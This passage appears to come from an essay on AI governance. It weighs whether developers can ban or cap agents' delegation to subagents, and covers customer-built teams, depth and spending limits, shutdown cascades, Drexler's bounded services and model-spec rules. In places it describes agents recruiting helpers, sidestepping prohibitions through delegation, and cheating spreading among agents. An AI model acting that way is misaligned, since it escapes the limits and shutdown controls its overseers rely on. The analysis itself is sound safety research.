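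The same reasoning also favours an agent that is free to delegate, but less strongly. An agent under a ban gives up much less than a tool does, because it can still search, write programs and send emails. Many of the teams in the tests with equal budgets also did worse than single agents, so they had evidently not learned when not to delegate. One of Gwern's own examples supports working alone. Human chess players at first improved a program's play by choosing among its suggestions, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided the games. A strong agent may likewise gain little from weaker helpers, though equally strong ones could still save it time.

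One reply to the point about intelligence is that most of an AI's ability comes from training a large model to predict existing data, and that acting adds comparatively little. If so, restricting how an agent acts shouldn't limit the underlying model. But restricted agents could still lose customers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the spread of agents to business sense and to what users want. Gwern accepts that law or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

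### Teams that customers build

A ban can also fail even if the developer keeps it, because customers can combine several restricted agents into a team. The agent may suggest this. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines asking an advice-giving AI for the best plan that its owner's resources allow. The AI is one of those resources, so for almost any goal the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". Similarly, an agent asked how to get 100 contracts translated by tonight will probably recommend opening ten sessions. A doing-it-yourself objective doesn't prevent this recommendation if the task is to write a plan, because the agent has written the plan itself.

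A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and then stop would have no reason to create subagents. Another person gave the example of Google Maps, which doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. For the contracts, a tool needs no hidden motive to suggest such a plan, since ten sessions are the quickest way.

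The advice is easy to follow. An employee can paste ten contracts into each of ten windows, and a programmer can write a script that does this every morning. *Can one agent start another?* (Houwing, 2026) describes a "dark factory" for software, in which a few people set up the system and agents do most of the planning, coding, reviewing and deploying. Osmani thinks that some people who use a manager agent may already be running hundreds or thousands of agents (*Agentic Autonomy Levels*, 2026).

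How much the ban still achieves depends on whether a person or another AI orchestrates the agents. If a person opens the ten sessions, that person has chosen the number and can close them, and none of the agents has a reason to recruit an eleventh. But the customer may instead use another developer's AI as the orchestrator. A ban on delegating does not stop an agent from accepting delegated work, so the ten restricted agents become workers for a system that has no such restriction. The restricted agents' developer could forbid this in its terms of use, but an orchestrator's instructions can look exactly like a person's.

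Restrictions on each agent can also fail to limit what the agents do together. Suppose one agent's task is to write a detailed plan for maximising profit, and another's is to carry out whatever plan is in the file. Each task is narrow, but together the agents pursue profit without limit. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives a more ordinary example, where a company lets a person draft a payment or approve one, but not both in the same workflow. Armesto and Kolb conclude that permission for each step is not enough and that some rules have to cover the whole sequence. A developer that wants to limit what a team of agents can do therefore has to set limits for the customer's whole account, and even those fail if the customer uses agents from several developers.

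This loophole makes the ban cheaper to keep. In the example with the large gap, suppose nine in ten of the customers who would have left build their own teams instead. Lost revenue falls from $150 million to $15 million. If the developer's researchers build teams too, they don't fall behind, so the ban costs less than the $20 million it saves. But that saving depends on the ban preventing as many accidents as before, which is doubtful once so many customers are working around it.

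### Why it might survive

A developer that bans delegation should lose few customers for step-by-step work, where a single agent does about as well as a team. It may even win some, because a single agent usually uses fewer tokens and leaves one record to read. A bank that has to explain a decision to its regulator may well prefer a single record to those of thirty subagents. The ban could therefore last as a feature of some products, but it would then protect only the people those products affect.

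OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives software developers broad latitude over their own products. OpenAI explains that it expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users to be less competitive. That may be true of rules that merely annoy users, but a buyer who wants predictability would choose the restriction.

Some people who worry about AI make a similar argument for "restrained" systems, whose goals don't keep expanding as more resources become available. They answer the objection that such systems would be uncompetitive by saying that most people don't want to take over the world, so there will be plenty of customers. They also ask whether restraint would be any more of a burden than making an AI share its user's goals, a burden many developers already accept.

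The company with 100 contracts fits this description because it wants only its own contracts translated. But it wants them by Friday, and a team may finish sooner than a single agent. The reply therefore supports finite goals well but working alone less well. Restraint limits how much a system tries to achieve, while a ban on delegation limits how it may achieve it, so the ban can lose customers even when the job is small.

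Some human duties are closer to a ban. A student can't send a friend to sit an exam, and a juror can't hire a substitute. These rules have lasted even though breaking them could be very convenient. They apply to everyone taking part, somebody checks identities, and the result is worthless if the wrong person produces it. An employer can't judge a candidate by an exam that someone else sat. But a translated contract is just as useful whoever translated it, so the customer has no reason of its own to enforce a ban. The comparison suggests that a ban could last where the work is itself a test of the agent, or where the law requires a particular, inspected system. Elsewhere, it would need an enforcer whose interests differ from the customer's.

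### Limits short of a ban

A developer that can't maintain a complete ban might be able to maintain a limit on delegation. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes several limits that software can enforce. In depth-bounded delegation, whoever grants the authority also sets K, the number of times agents may pass it on. An agent with K = 0 can't pass on its authority, and K = 1 corresponds to a nesting depth of one. K doesn't limit the number of subagents at each level, so a developer would also need to cap their number or spending. Even K = 0 wouldn't stop an agent from paying a freelancer who needs no access to the company's files.

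Ibrahim and Li also want permissions to narrow as they pass down the chain. In one of their examples, Bob authorises an agent for an hour, and a folder that Bob can view contains a design document. The agent can open the document only if its authority comes from someone who can view it and the agent also has an active session in the right part of the company:

Files the agent may open = files its chain of delegation covers ∩ files its session covers

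The symbol ∩ means that a file must be on both lists. When the hour is up, the first list is empty and the agent loses access.

If permissions can only shrink as agents delegate, an orchestrator with access to 100 contracts can start a thousand subagents and they still can't open a contract outside the 100. Spending limits need an additional rule, because giving the same limit to several subagents increases the total they can spend. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000. If that agent gave each of two subagents its own $50,000 limit, neither would have a larger limit than its parent, but together they could trade $100,000. To prevent this, the software has to subtract each grant from what the parent has left.

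*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, combines many such limits in one framework. Under it, an agent does simple, low-risk tasks itself, because finding, instructing and checking a helper can take more effort than the task is worth. If monitoring finds suspicious behaviour, the system immediately cancels permissions all the way down the chain. For long chains, the paper proposes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything its helpers do or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent has no money of its own, so accepting liability means something only if a company would pay for any damage.

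A developer could also make subagents stop when their parent stops. This addresses Armstrong's worry that switching off the first system achieves little once it has helpers. But work may end halfway, for instance after a payment is made and before anyone records it. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asked models to prepare for sudden shutdowns by making backups and documenting what they had done.

If agents may delegate only on request, a person still makes the decision, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking. In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) proposes a check by an outside system whenever the task changes materially, so that the agent's drive to finish doesn't determine what it may do. An agent translating contracts would need new permission to start renegotiating them, but not to move on to the next contract.

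| Limit | Safety benefit it keeps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | Short chains, which people can trace | A very large number of subagents on one level |
| Cap on number or spending | A bound on the total scale | Pressure to get the cap raised |
| Permissions that only shrink | No access beyond the parent's | Fast, large-scale action within that access |
| Subagents that end with their parent | One switch stops them all | Work that ends halfway |
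| Delegation only on request | A person decides whether to use helpers | Approval out of habit |

These limits should be much easier to keep than a ban. On many tasks, the first few helpers bring most of the gain in speed. In Anthropic's tests, doubling a team from five agents to ten saved hardly any more time, so a developer that set a cap of five might lose few customers. But unlike a doing-it-yourself objective, the limits don't remove the incentive to recruit, because an agent with an outcome objective and a cap of five subagents still stands to gain from a sixth.

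### Division of labour as a safeguard

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from the opposite idea, that people can get everything they want from advanced AI through many bounded services. Each service does a particular kind of task, and developing new services is itself a service. Agents are just one kind of product in this scheme. Drexler gives language translation as an example of a service that could exceed human ability and still be safe.

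Under Drexler's proposal, the company with 100 contracts might buy translation from one developer and checking from another, while its own staff decide what to order. Separate services can compete with and check one another, and Drexler considers collusion between them fragile and easy to disrupt. A ban on delegation would work against this separation, because a single agent that must translate, check, file and pay needs all those abilities and permissions. A fault in that agent could therefore do more damage than a fault in any one service.

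This is a serious objection to the ban, but it depends on who connects the services. If employees connect them, the company has many suppliers and no AI in overall charge, whereas an AI orchestrator can pursue a broad goal through services that are all narrow. Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. Gwern's argument about slow human checks suggests that people will hand over at least the routine ones, and today's orchestrators already decide which work to assign and to whom. The checks also have to be independent. Tomašev and colleagues warn that reliance on a few underlying models can make many agents fail together, and cheating spread among the agents in Vaid's experiments, which shows that agents can also learn bad habits from one another.

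Drexler acknowledges that AI services could help people build dangerous agents and empower bad actors. His proposal and the ban both aim to avoid a single system with a broad goal and unlimited means. Bounded services with a person in charge probably achieve this aim better when the work divides into clear parts. A lone agent is still the better choice when each step depends on the last.

### Who could hold the limits in place?

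Developers' published rules already restrict delegation. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec prohibited models from acquiring resources or starting subagents unless their instructions explicitly authorised it. A model that delegated had to make sure that its subagents, and any subagents they started, kept to the same limits and obeyed requests to stop. Every grant of autonomy also had to include a time after which the model would stop acting until someone renewed the grant. The spec completely prohibited models from accumulating computing power or money as a goal of their own.

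That is close to delegation on request, and one sentence from a customer was enough to authorise it. OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and reports a new note that models should not get round prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. That closes an obvious loophole, at least on paper. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI moved its section on controlling side effects from the level that nobody outside the company can override to one that users can override. OpenAI made this change on its own authority, though it may make little practical difference.

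Anthropic's constitution for Claude permits subagents. Its restrictions are mostly on power, which Claude is not supposed to seek in unauthorised ways. Neither company has adopted anything like a doing-it-yourself objective, and either can rewrite its rules when a competitor gets ahead.

Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to weaken safety checks, because an agent that skips an expensive check can offer a lower price or a faster answer. They recommend "safety floors", which are checks that nobody may skip for efficiency on certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions or the handling of health data. A floor that applies to everyone removes the advantage of being first to drop the check. In the example with two developers, it would keep both at the outcome where each gains $15 million.

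Developers could try to reach the same result by agreeing among themselves, but competition law makes that risky. If they agreed to cap every product at five subagents, customers could argue that competitors had conspired to sell them a slower product. Each developer can still adopt a cap by itself, and a large buyer can require one in its contracts. A legislature can impose a cap on all developers, though only within its own borders. An inspector could then check whether a product starts more subagents than the law allows, but would find it much harder to detect a customer who gets around the cap by opening the product in ten windows.
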